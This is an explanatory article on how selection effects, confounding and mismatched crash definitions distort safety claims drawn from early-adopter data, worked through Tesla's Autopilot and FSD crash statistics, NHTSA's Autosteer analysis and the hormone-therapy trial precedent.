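# Selection effects in early-adopter data used to support AI safety claims

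## How can early users make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is?

AI developers often cite a system's record in use as evidence that it is safe. A carmaker reports how many miles its customers drive per crash with driver assistance switched on, and a chatbot company reports what share of its answers users rate well. This deployment evidence is attractive because, unlike laboratory tests, it comes from real roads and real conversations. But much of it comes from early adopters, who use a product before most of its eventual users do, either because they chose to or because the developer admitted them first. Early adopters may be better drivers than later users, or may use the product for easier things. Statisticians call the resulting distortion a selection effect, which arises when the people, occasions or incidents in the data are not a fair sample of those the claim is about.

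### Rates, exposure and benchmarks

Suppose one chatbot gets 100 reports of harmful advice in a million conversations, and another gets 1,000 in 100 million. The second has ten times as many reports but a tenth of the rate. The rate is incidents divided by exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about automated driving in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. A fleet that covers more miles, or drives in harder places, has more chances to crash, so its crash count can rise even if the cars drive no worse.

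Researchers cannot calculate crash rates from the main American register of crashes involving vehicle automation because it lacks mileage, as Goodall (2024) points out in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required manufacturers to report certain crashes since 2021, but it does not require them to report mileage. Few operators publish it. Mileage is available for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis by Teoh and colleagues that puts Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

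"Ten times safer" compares a system's rate with a benchmark, which is the rate for humans or for no system. The phrase doesn't specify which humans or which crashes are counted. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) shows how much both choices affect the comparison. The average driver's record includes drunk and distracted driving, so an automated car that matches it is "somewhere between drunk and sober". The paper uses data from a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 people. It estimates 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles for all driving and 1,347, a third fewer, for a driver who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious.

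The choice of which crashes to count matters far more. The sensor-based figure of 2,020 includes low-speed bumps that did no damage. In NHTSA's figures for 2018, there were only 208 police-reportable crashes (those serious enough that a driver would be expected to report them) per 100 million miles. If a developer counted only police-reportable crashes for its own cars and compared them with the sensor-based figure, its cars would appear almost ten times safer than human drivers even if they drove exactly as people do.

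### Who has the system, when they use it, and what gets recorded

Selection can enter at three points, the first of which is who gets the system. Neither buyers of new cars nor testers picked by a company are representative of all drivers. California's early road tests are an extreme case, because developers had to put a trained safety driver behind the wheel. Goodall (2021) reports that between September 2014 and November 2018 these drivers made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in 3,669,472 miles, or about one every 23 miles. Studies that used equivalent crash definitions found that the test cars and their trained drivers together crashed less often than the general public. Goodall thinks this result probably would not carry over to owners who are tired, distracted or new to the technology, and this seems right.

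People who have a system choose when to use it. Surveys cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) found that a quarter to a third of owners of partially automated cars rarely use the automation, some of them because they worry about its safety. The others use it selectively. Before November 2022, for example, Tesla's customers used the company's driver assistance almost exclusively on motorways. Studies have found that partial automation performs badly in snow, at roadworks and on roads with worn lane markings, conditions in which a sensible driver would take over before any trouble began.

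Finally, an incident appears in the data only if somebody records it. NHTSA has estimated that 15% of injury crashes and 24% of damage-only crashes are never reported to the police, and that another 9% and 24%, respectively, are reported but never entered in a database. Those estimates come from telephone surveys that depend on people remembering minor crashes from the past year, so the true gaps may be wider.

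Missing incidents can reverse the direction of an estimated effect as well as change its size. *Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer* (Dufournet, 2018) examined a common method that uses only files of severe crashes and compares drivers who caused them with drivers who did not. The paper used a mathematical model instead of real crashes, so the true effect of each factor was known. The method's estimates differed from the truth by up to a factor of five, and a protective factor that makes people drive more slowly could look harmful. This can happen because files of severe crashes leave out the crashes that slower driving prevented or kept minor, which account for most of its benefit.

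### Selection effects and confounding

These cases involve two kinds of error, selection effects and confounding. Suppose a carmaker surveys owners who still use its lane-keeping feature after a year and finds that nearly all of them feel safe with it. This result reflects a selection effect, because the owners whom the feature frightened have stopped using it and never receive the questionnaire. Now suppose drivers switch a system on in dry weather and off in snow. Its crash rate will be low partly because dry roads are safer. This is confounding, in which the system's effect is mixed with that of something else, here the weather, that affects both use of the system and the risk of harm.

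Finding the missing owners would fix the survey, but the weather comparison would mislead even if the data included every mile and every crash. The two errors usually occur together in deployment data, because drivers create the confounding when they choose when to use a system.

An invented example with two kinds of road shows how large the effect can be. Crashes run at 1 per million miles on motorways and 3 per million on city streets, and they do so whether the system is on or off. By construction, then, the system has no effect on safety. Drivers do 90% of their system miles on motorways, but only 30% of their manual miles. With ten million miles of each, the record looks like this:

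| | Motorway miles | City miles | Motorway crashes | City crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 9 million | 1 million | 9 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Manual driving | 3 million | 7 million | 3 | 21 | 2.4 |

A system that has no effect on crashes appears to halve them, even though all the data are reported accurately. More data would not help, because after a billion miles the two rates would still be 1.2 and 2.4, with less random error. Standardisation corrects the problem here by recalculating one rate as if its miles had the same mix of roads as the other's, which makes the two rates equal.

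The mix of roads can also make a harmful system look safe. If switching the system on raised the crash rate by half on both kinds of road, its overall rate would be 1.8, still a quarter below that of manual driving. It would have to double the risk on every road before the two overall rates were equal.

Early users can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Suppose they are enthusiasts who want to test the system, so they use it in the city for 70% of its miles and drive the dull motorway stretches themselves, which make up 90% of their manual miles. A system that has no effect on safety would then appear to double the crash rate. One that prevented 40% of crashes on both kinds of road would show a rate of 1.44, against 1.2 for manual driving, and a newspaper could accurately report that it crashes 20% more often. A chatbot would also look more dangerous than it is if many of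 its first users tried to provoke harmful answers.

Differences in recording can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. A driverless car's sensors may log every scrape, while most human drivers' scrapes go unreported. If the developer publishes everything and a critic compares the total with police-reportable human crashes, a car that drove just like a person would seem to crash nearly ten times as often, based on Goodall's two crash rates for human drivers.

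### Who is driving: Level 2 and Level 4

The scope for selection depends on what the human still does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and most of the disputed evidence comes from two of these levels. At Level 2, or driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver constantly supervises (NHTSA's summary is "You Drive, You Monitor"). At Level 4, or driverless operation, the system does all the driving within set limits and needs no human driver (NHTSA's summary is "System Drives, You Ride").

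Drivers using Level 2 automation can make it look safer by switching it off when they see trouble coming. The difficult miles are then counted as manual driving, and any crash that follows may be too. NHTSA's reporting order partly addresses this by covering any crash in which the automation was in use within the previous 30 seconds, but it doesn't cover a crash if the driver switched the system off five minutes earlier because the weather looked bad. Supervising drivers also catch some of the system's mistakes, which makes it look safer than it would alone. Drivers can also make the system look more dangerous. Studies cited by the Congressional Research Service found that some drivers supervised poorly or relied on the system too much, which can lead to crashes that might not have happened in manual driving. Because a Level 2 crash rate measures the driver and the system together, it can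 change when the drivers change even if the software stays the same.

A passenger in a Level 4 taxi cannot take over at difficult junctions, so those miles stay in the record. The company still influences the record by choosing the operating domain, meaning the roads, places, speeds and weather in which the system is designed to work. A low crash rate inside that domain does not by itself show how safe the system would be outside it.

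### Three questions behind one figure

People use a figure such as "half as many crashes" to answer at least three different questions. A driver deciding whether to switch the system on wants to know whether doing so reduces harm for them on that road. In the two-road example, switching it on does not reduce harm.

An insurer may care only whether the system's users are safer than average, whatever the cause. The insurer can't tell that from the 1.2 either, because that figure excludes the miles those users drive by hand. If one group of owners drove all twenty million miles in the table, their overall rate would be 1.8, and the insurer would need to compare that with the rate for everyone else.

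A regulator has to judge whether the system will be safe for the next million users. If those users split their miles with the system on evenly between motorway and city, the crash rate for those miles rises from 1.2 to 2.0, an increase of two-thirds, even though the software hasn't changed.

In a well-documented precedent from medicine, several observational studies in the 1980s and 1990s found less coronary heart disease among women who took hormone replacement therapy after menopause. Observational studies follow people who have made their own choices about treatment. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) cites a 1998 pooling of these studies in which women on combined oestrogen and progestin had about a third less heart disease (relative risk 0.66). The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to the combined treatment or a placebo. *Risks and benefits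 of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports that the treated group instead had a 29% higher rate of heart disease (95% confidence interval 2% to 63%), or 7 extra cases per 10,000 women per year.

Confounding is part of the explanation. Women who took hormones tended to be richer and healthier and to exercise more, according to *Coronary Artery Disease in Women*. Selection also mattered, because studies of existing users leave out women whom the treatment harmed early on (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*). *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalyzed one of the large observational studies by comparing women who started treatment with women who did not. The risk ratio was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 for the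 whole follow-up, with wide margins of error but similar to the trial's results. Suissa puts more weight on the mistake of counting the years before a woman began treatment as treated years, even though she had to survive them to begin.

The randomised trial did not answer the third question for everyone, though. Its participants were 50 to 79, and many were long past menopause. *The impact of hormone replacement therapy on cardiovascular health in postmenopausal women* reviews later breakdowns of the trial's data. Among women who started the combined treatment within ten years of menopause or before 60, the ratio was 0.76, but the interval (0.50 to 1.16) was too wide to rule out no effect. Women who started more than twenty years after menopause, or at 70 or older, had a higher risk. In November 2025 the FDA, the American drug regulator, began removing the heart-disease statements from the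 most prominent warning on these products, and it now cites randomised evidence of lower overall mortality among women who start early.

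## What did Tesla claim about crashes, and how were the figures calculated?

Tesla publishes the best-known safety figures for driver assistance, which cover two Level 2 systems. Autopilot, released in October 2015, steers and controls speed mainly on motorways. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns, stops at traffic lights and drives on city streets. Over ten years, Tesla's headline claim rose from 1.4 times better than American drivers to ten times better, then fell to seven or eight. Because the system, the definition of a crash and the benchmark all changed during that time, the figures don't show how much the cars improved.

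### One death in 130 million miles

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that was crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. In a statement reprinted by WRAL TechWire (2016), Tesla said this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one death every 94 million miles for all vehicles in the United States. Tesla also claimed that Autopilot, with a driver overseeing it, brought a "statistically significant improvement in safety" over manual driving.

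A single death can't support that claim. If deaths happen at random at a steady rate, one death in 130 million miles is compatible (at the usual 95% level) with a true rate anywhere from one per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. Autopilot could therefore be anywhere from four times as deadly as the average vehicle to more than fifty times safer. A second death the next day would have cut Tesla's figure to 65 million miles per death, well below the national figure. *How safe is Tesla Autopilot* (2016) took all of Tesla's numbers as accurate and still concluded that the company was far from showing its system was as good as a normal vehicle.

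The benchmark was also a poor match because it covered every kind of vehicle on every kind of road. Bryant Walker Smith of the University of South Carolina, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Tesla's Dubious Claims About Autopilot's Safety Record*, called comparisons between Autopilot and population-wide statistics "ludicrous on their face". He pointed out that Tesla's large, expensive cars protect their occupants better than most vehicles, whoever is driving.

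### The regulator's 40%

Tesla's safety claims seemed to gain better support in January 2017, when NHTSA closed its investigation of the Florida crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) compared airbag crashes per mile in 43,781 Teslas before and after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. It reported that the crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent". According to a footnote, the rates covered all miles, not only those on Autopilot. In principle that is a strength, because drivers who use Autopilot only on easy roads can't distort a comparison that includes all their driving.

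However, NHTSA published no crash counts or mileages. Quality Control Systems, a small research firm in Maryland, asked for them in February 2017, sued, and received them in November 2018. Its 2019 report, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, reconstructs the calculation. The agency had divided 86 crashes by 64.8 million miles before Autosteer installation and 192 crashes by 235.9 million miles after it, which gives 1.33 and 0.81 crashes per million miles.

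The mileage data were a bigger problem than the crash data. The calculation needed each car's odometer reading at installation. Tesla had apparently supplied the last reading before installation and the next reading after it, and for most cars these were far apart or missing. NHTSA left out the miles it could not assign to the period before or after installation, but still counted the crashes.

| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before | Crashes after | Miles after |
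|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither (NHTSA assumed Autosteer came with the car) | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

Eighteen of the 86 "before" crashes therefore came from groups of cars with no "before" miles, which could only raise the "before" rate. For the cars with a gap, the unplaced miles came to about 59 million, or 2.6 times their recorded "before" miles. If the cars drove all of those miles before installation, this group's crash rate rose by about 60% after Autosteer was installed, but if they drove them all afterward, the rate fell by more than three-quarters.

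Only the 5,714 cars with identical readings have complete mileage, and their crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer became available, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This increase is not a reliable replacement for the original headline figure. Quality Control Systems found that cars in this group with more miles had fewer crashes, which is odd enough to cast doubt on the data. The comparison also excludes any car destroyed in a crash before Autosteer became available, so the "before" rate may be too low. This guaranteed survival counts against Autosteer, whereas in the hormone researchers' version of the mistake it favoured the treatment. However, some of the "before" miles date from a time when the cars lacked automatic emergency braking, which may have raised the "before" rate.

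Tesla replied, in Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*, that the firm had dismissed all but 5,714 of the cars and that its analysis covered about 0.5% of the miles Teslas had driven by then. The first point is fair, but the second is irrelevant because miles driven after 2016 can't correct a calculation made with data from 2016. NHTSA had already played down the 40% figure before this reply. After Tesla cited the figure following another fatal Autopilot crash in March 2018, the agency responded that it had made only a "cursory comparison", which "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018). The data don't show whether Autosteer raised or lowered the crash rate.

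### From quarterly reports to "10 times safer"

In October 2018 Tesla began publishing crash figures every quarter. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so chance affects their rate less. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla touts Autopilot's safety record, though experts allege data shenanigans* reported that Tesla's first release gave one crash or near miss per 3.34 million miles on Autopilot and compared this with an NHTSA figure of one crash per 492,000 miles nationwide. The newspaper objected that Autopilot was mainly for limited-access highways while the national figure covered all roads, and that Tesla's drivers were richer than average and had newer cars.

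Tesla continued to make the same comparison for seven years, and the ratio grew. The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023) reported 0.18 accidents per million miles on Autopilot and 0.31 for FSD away from highways, against 1.53 for the average American vehicle. InsideEVs (2025) reported 6.36 million miles per crash on Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, against a national figure of 702,000. Autopilot was about nine times better on this measure, although its miles per crash had fallen for three quarters in a row.

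In July 2025 Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's chief financial officer, told investors that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would help sales. In May 2026 Reuters published an examination of Tesla's statistics that traced the tenfold figure to data combining FSD with Autopilot, a simpler product. Autopilot is used mostly on motorways, where all cars crash less, so its miles accounted for a good deal of the safety advantage that Taneja attributed to FSD.

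Tesla removed the Autopilot miles in November 2025. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reported that the new page showed 715 "major collisions" in more than 3.6 billion FSD miles in North America, or one per 5.11 million miles, compared with one per 699,000 miles nationwide. Tesla rounded this to "7x fewer". Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the February 2026 update. Tesla's page still showed the same headline rates when the fleet passed ten billion FSD miles later that year (Electrek, 2026). Tesla has since added figures from about 70,000 European drivers (EVwire, 2026).

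| Date of figures | What Tesla counted | Miles per event, Tesla | Miles per event, US | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Deaths, Autopilot | 130 million | 94 million | 1.4 |
| Third quarter 2018 | Crashes and near misses, Autopilot | 3.34 million | 492,000 | 6.8 |
| Third quarter 2025 | Crashes, Autopilot | 6.36 million | 702,000 | 9.1 |
| November 2025 | Major collisions, FSD | 5.11 million | 699,000 | 7.3 |
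| February 2026 | Major collisions, FSD | 5.3 million | 660,000 | 8.0 |

Part of the latest rise comes from the benchmark, the national figure, which got worse by about 6% between November and February. Tesla's own figure improved by about 4% over the same period.

### The revision of January 2023

The quarterly reports also compared Autopilot with manually driven Teslas, and in January 2023 Tesla revised those figures for every past quarter. Goodall recovered the old versions from the Internet Archive. Until early 2021, Tesla had given two manual rates, one for driving with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking and one for driving without them. The revised reports gave a single rate for all driving without Autopilot. Tesla said it revised the figures because it had found double-counted crashes, events in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed, and invalid mileage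 records.

A combined rate must lie between the two rates it combines, and nearer to the one with more miles behind it. Automatic emergency braking comes on by default whenever a Tesla starts, and a study of cars brought in for servicing found that 93% of front crash prevention systems were switched on. So the combined rate should have been close to the rate with active safety features. It was much closer to the other one. In the first quarter of 2020 the old rates were 44.1 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 64.1 without them, and the revised rate was 61.3. If *w* is the share of manual miles with the features on, then

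61.3 = 44.1*w* + 64.1(1 − *w*),

which gives *w* = 0.14. Tesla's drivers would have had to cover about six times as many miles without active safety features as with them. And that was the least strange of the quarters. In eight of the eleven that Goodall could test, the revised rate was higher than both old rates, which is impossible for an average of the two, so Tesla must also have changed the underlying counts.

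The change favoured Autopilot. In the original figures for that quarter, Teslas driven manually with active safety features crashed 2.1 times as often per mile as Teslas on Autopilot. In the revised figures, the only manual rate left was 3.0 times the Autopilot rate.

Goodall considers several explanations. Tesla may have counted a mile as "with active safety features" only if every feature was running, but the features could never all run at once, since one works only below 10 mph and another only above 40 mph. Tesla may also have used some other sorting rule, or some crashes with active safety features may be missing from the data. He doesn't claim to know which explanation is right. He has been a paid expert witness against Tesla, which is a reason to check his calculations. Anyone can do so, because all the crash rates he uses are Tesla's.

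Tesla's newer figures support his suspicion. The February 2026 update lists about 35 billion manual miles with active safety features and 214 million without. He expected the first number to be larger, and it is about 160 times the second. The definitions have changed, and the second group now consists of old cars that never had the features, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. The new rate with active safety features is about 45 crashes per 100 million miles, close to the average of 48.7 in the original reports and far below the 72.3 in the revised ones.

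### How the current figure works

Tesla has described its method more explicitly since November 2025. The news article *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* quotes its definition of a "major" collision as one that fires an airbag or another single-use restraint. The cars report these collisions automatically, and Tesla counts them regardless of fault. In its 2020 impact report, Tesla estimated that a similar threshold included nearly any crash above about 12 mph. A collision counts as an FSD collision if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. Tesla divides the miles driven on FSD by the number of these collisions, using a rolling twelve months of data.

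According to its method page, Tesla calculates the national benchmark by dividing total vehicle miles from the Federal Highway Administration by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes covered by the Crash Investigation Sampling System. This NHTSA system samples police-reported crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Tesla rejected two other federal sources, one covering all police-reported crashes, about 72% of which only damage property, and the other covering only fatal crashes. Of the three, tow-away crashes are the closest match to airbag crashes, but the two categories are not the same.

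The federal sources do not separate motorways (Tesla's "highways") from other roads in a way that matches Tesla's data, yet Tesla publishes a "US average" for each. It gets them from its own cars. Tesla works out how the crash rate of manually driven Teslas on motorways compares with their rate on all roads, then applies that proportion to the national rate:

US motorway rate = US overall rate × (manual Tesla motorway rate ÷ manual Tesla overall rate)

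As a result, FSD's lead over the "US average" on motorways is its lead over manual Teslas on motorways multiplied by manual Teslas' lead over the whole country on all roads. It contains no information about how other American cars fare on motorways. Tesla's figures are consistent with this. In November 2025 its motorway figures were about 8.9 million miles per major collision for FSD, 5 million for manual Teslas with active safety features and 1.5 million for the "US average". FSD's ratio to the "US average" was therefore 5.9, which is its ratio to manual Teslas (1.8) multiplied by the ratio of manual Teslas to the "US average" (3.3). In the February figures, the ratio of manual Teslas to the country as a whole was also 3.3 (2.2 million miles against 660,000).

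Tesla similarly estimates the national rate of minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own manually driven cars. Its claim of "7x fewer minor collisions" than the average American therefore depends on a national rate that nobody has measured. Tesla defends the method by calling its manually driven fleet "reasonably representative", with over three million vehicles spread across every state and more than 30 billion miles driven a year. But even a fleet that large can differ from the rest of the country's vehicles in who drives them and where.

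### Airbags, tow trucks and old cars

The largest error that anyone has quantified comes from comparing Tesla crashes that set off airbags with national crashes that required a tow truck. A car often needs towing after a crash too mild to set off its airbags, so the national rate includes many crashes that Tesla would leave out of its own. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the tenfold comparison for Reuters. He counted only airbag crashes on both sides, using information available in the federal data that Tesla had already used. He found that Teslas on FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, not ten times. Two other researchers checked his calculations and agreed with them.

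Benedetti corrected the older claim, but the benchmark barely changed in November 2025, so the same correction should shrink the newer claim by a similar factor. A ratio of three implies that the average American vehicle goes about 2.1 million miles between airbag crashes. FSD's 5.1 million miles would then be roughly 2.4 times the average, rather than seven. By the same rough arithmetic, a modern Tesla driven by hand (2.2 million miles) would do hardly better than the average vehicle.

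That would be a poor result for a modern Tesla, because the average vehicle is much older. S&P Global Mobility data cited by Reuters put the average Tesla at 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle at 12.8. Most carmakers have added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring since the average vehicle was built, so a new car of almost any brand should beat the national average. Benedetti did not adjust for this, and he warned Reuters that his threefold figure does not mean FSD is three times safer than the average driver.

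To address the age problem, Tesla reports a separate rate for its oldest cars, which lack active safety features and are about as old as the average vehicle. They go 855,000 miles between major collisions, which is close to the national figure of 660,000 only because the Tesla figure is based on airbag crashes and the national one on tow-away crashes. If both were based on airbag crashes, the old Teslas would crash more than twice as often as the fleet they are supposed to represent.

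The national average also includes freight trucks and motorcycles. This matters most for Tesla's claim that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. Researchers told Reuters the claim was meaningless because it assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas would replace every vehicle on the road and that each would be at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters regarded the company's safety report as misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

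### Crashes that Tesla does not count

Tesla says it uses a five-second window to count crashes in which the driver takes over, or the system disengages, just before impact. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds, and its 2017 investigation of Autopilot used 15. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that drivers facing an unexpected danger can take much longer than five seconds to react, so a longer window would probably reveal more crashes in which FSD played a part.

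He is probably right, but many crashes would have to be missing from the FSD count to change the comparison much. In the February 2026 figures, Teslas on FSD went 2.4 times as far between major collisions as manually driven Teslas with active safety features. To close that gap, Tesla would have to move about 1,050 collisions from the manual column to the FSD column, more than the 830 it attributes to FSD in total. Moving 83, a tenth of the FSD total, would cut FSD's distance between collisions from 5.3 to 4.8 million miles and leave the manual figure almost unchanged.

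Lost reports are a separate problem that affects the worst crashes most. Tesla learns of a crash when the car transmits a signal, and a violent enough impact can destroy the equipment that sends it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received any data. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that damage and poor mobile reception can affect what it captures, as the Office of Senator Markey (2026) notes in a letter. Crashes this severe are a small part of all airbag crashes, so missing some may not change the headline rate much, but a death rate calculated from the same signals could be badly wrong. Tesla doesn't publish a death rate, saying its cars can't tell whether anyone was hurt. Koopman finds this unconvincing, since Tesla has to report deaths to NHTSA and could also check the records of its own insurance business.

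The national figures also omit some crashes, because they include only those reported to the police. Tesla cites a 2023 estimate that 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. These omissions make Tesla look worse by comparison, but the effect is probably modest here because people are more likely to report a crash that leaves a car undrivable.

### Tesla against Tesla

Tesla acknowledges that its national benchmark has limitations, some of which could push the average up and others down. It relies instead on comparing FSD with Teslas that people drive by hand, which it calls "the most direct and statistically valid comparison setup", because the cars belong to one fleet and report crashes in the same way. This comparison handles the counting problems well. Both sides count airbag crashes, neither depends on tow trucks or police reports, and the difference in age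 should be much smaller. Lost signals should also affect both sides, though perhaps not equally, since FSD is used more at motorway speeds.

Koopman agrees that this is the right baseline for judging whether driving is safer with FSD on than off, but points out that it makes the claim much smaller. He divides 8.9 million miles by 5 million to get a ratio of 1.8, "if the analysis were sound (which it is not)". His figures are for motorways, where Tesla's tables for 2025 give the same ratio. The February update's ratio of 2.4 covers all roads, and is higher partly because FSD does a larger share of its miles on motorways.

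Neither number is adjusted for who was driving or in what conditions. Koopman divides Tesla's 6.4 billion FSD miles by the roughly 2.9 million American vehicles equipped for the system and gets about 2,200 miles per vehicle over its lifetime, a small fraction of what most cars cover. Some owners never use FSD, and the others use it for only some of their driving. FSD also reportedly switches off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too, so the worst of those miles may be counted as manual driving. Koopman writes that a like-for-like comparison might or might not show that FSD is more dangerous than manual driving, and he concludes that Tesla's report establishes nothing useful about FSD's safety.

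The comparison within Tesla's fleet avoids the worst counting errors and shows the size of the gap in crash rates, but differences in drivers and driving conditions might explain the whole gap. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document the company prepared for European regulators, accepts that drivers' choices about when to use FSD may introduce selection effects. It lists traffic, weather and time of day among the factors Tesla could not control for, and describes the results as "observational associations", not causal estimates.

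## How much of the driver-assistance advantage comes from easier roads and different drivers?

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimates how much of Autopilot's advantage over manual driving comes from its heavier use on motorways. In Tesla's quarterly figures from July 2018 to March 2021, cars on Autopilot crashed on average 43% less often per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Adjusting for road type reduced the difference to 10%.

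Adjusting for road type requires knowing how much more often Teslas crash on other roads than on motorways, which nobody has measured well. Across the plausible values, Autopilot looks anywhere from about a fifth safer than manual driving to somewhat more dangerous.

### Where drivers switch the system on

Tesla's quarterly reports gave miles per crash but no breakdown by road type, so Goodall used one from an unpublished 2018 study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They recorded 323,384 miles of everyday driving in 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more accounted for 93% of the Autopilot miles but only 30% of the manual ones. Goodall treated these roads as motorways, which is roughly right, although some ordinary roads also have a 55 mph limit.

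The sample of twenty-five Teslas, driven largely around Boston, is small, but studies of other cars gave similar results. Drivers of a Range Rover and a Volvo did between 81% and 93% of their assisted miles on motorways. For Super Cruise, General Motors' Level 2 system, the share was 99%, more because of GM's restrictions than drivers' choices. According to *Large-Scale Telematics-Based L2 Super Cruise Field Evaluation* (LeBlanc, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022), drivers can switch Super Cruise on only where GM has mapped the road, and the first maps covered only limited-access motorways. Tesla only recommended that drivers keep Autopilot to motorways, so the 93% for Teslas also reflects drivers' choices.

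### Goodall's calculation

Goodall standardised the crash rates using data from the study, described earlier, that put cameras and sensors in some 3,500 people's cars. Its drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on motorways, and they drove 28% of their miles on motorways. Goodall used the crash ratio to recalculate both Tesla rates for the same mix of roads.

The first quarter of 2021 shows how this works. Tesla reported the equivalent of 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot and 48.8 for manual driving with active safety features. If *m* is the crash rate on motorways, the rate on other roads is 2.01*m*, and the two reported rates are averages weighted by the miles on each kind of road:

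Autopilot: 23.9 = 0.93*m* + 0.07 × 2.01*m*, so *m* = 22.3 and the rate on other roads is 44.9.

Manual: 48.8 = 0.30*m* + 0.70 × 2.01*m*, so *m* = 28.6 and the rate on other roads is 57.5.

The last step is to average each pair of rates again, with 28% of the miles on motorways and 72% elsewhere. Autopilot's rate rises to 38.6. The manual rate barely changes, to 49.4, because manual miles already had nearly that mix (Goodall's table has 49.5 because of rounding). Autopilot's advantage in that quarter therefore falls from 51% to 22%.

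This was one of Autopilot's better quarters. In the second and fourth quarters of 2019, its adjusted crash rate was 7% and 9% higher than the manual rate. Its adjusted advantage averaged only 2% over the first six quarters and 19% over the last five. Better software could explain the improvement, but so could the pandemic, which changed when and where people drove from early 2020. Tesla didn't publish crash counts or mileages with these rates, so nobody outside the company can calculate a margin of error for the 10%.

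The choice of 28% affects the two rates but not the comparison between them. Reweighting both to any other mix would multiply them by the same number. What matters is the risk ratio between other roads and motorways. If *k* stands for that ratio, then

adjusted Autopilot rate ÷ adjusted manual rate = (reported Autopilot rate ÷ reported manual rate) × (0.30 + 0.70*k*) ÷ (0.93 + 0.07*k*).

With *k* at 2.01, the correction multiplies Autopilot's relative crash rate by about 1.6.

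The formula assumes that *k*, the risk on other roads relative to motorways, is the same whether Autopilot is on or off. That is a large assumption, because Tesla recommended Autopilot only for motorways, and it is hard to test, because only 7% of Autopilot's miles were on other roads. If, for illustration, other roads were four times as risky as motorways with Autopilot on, instead of twice, the reported 23.9 would imply a rate of 19.8 on motorways, 31% below manual driving there, and 79 on other roads, 37% above manual driving there. The adjusted average would not show this difference, which a driver would want to know.

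Goodall used the rates that Tesla originally published. His later note on Tesla's revisions gives the replacement figures for the same quarter, 21.6 for Autopilot and 101.6 for all other driving. With those figures, the formula would still give Autopilot a 66% advantage after adjusting for roads. The choice between Tesla's two sets of figures therefore matters more than the adjustment. For the reasons given earlier, the original set deserves more trust.

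### Why the definition of a crash decides the answer

The figure of 2.01 is for crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to the police. The same camera study gives very different ratios for other kinds of crash:

| Crashes counted | Motorways, per 100 million miles | Other roads, per 100 million miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployed | 29 | 26 | 0.90 |
| Severe, including airbag crashes | 160 | 293 | 1.83 |
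| Severe or police-reportable | 386 | 776 | 2.01 |
| Minor | 569 | 2,455 | 4.31 |

Low-speed crashes are common on ordinary roads because of junctions and parked cars. Motorway crashes are rarer but happen at higher speeds, so about 3% of them set off an airbag, compared with less than 1% on other roads. Motorways therefore look very safe when minor crashes are counted, but much less safe when only airbag crashes are.

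Tesla counts a crash only if an airbag or other restraint deploys, which, taken literally, matches the first row. Goodall chose the third because it seemed closest to what Tesla described, though he doubts that the match is perfect. Judging by the rates, the first row is probably closer. Manually driven Teslas had 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles in early 2021. Over the same distance on all roads, drivers in the camera study had 27 airbag crashes and 668 crashes that were severe or police-reportable. For the third row to match Tesla's definition, Tesla's drivers would have to crash about one-fourteenth as often as drivers in the camera study.

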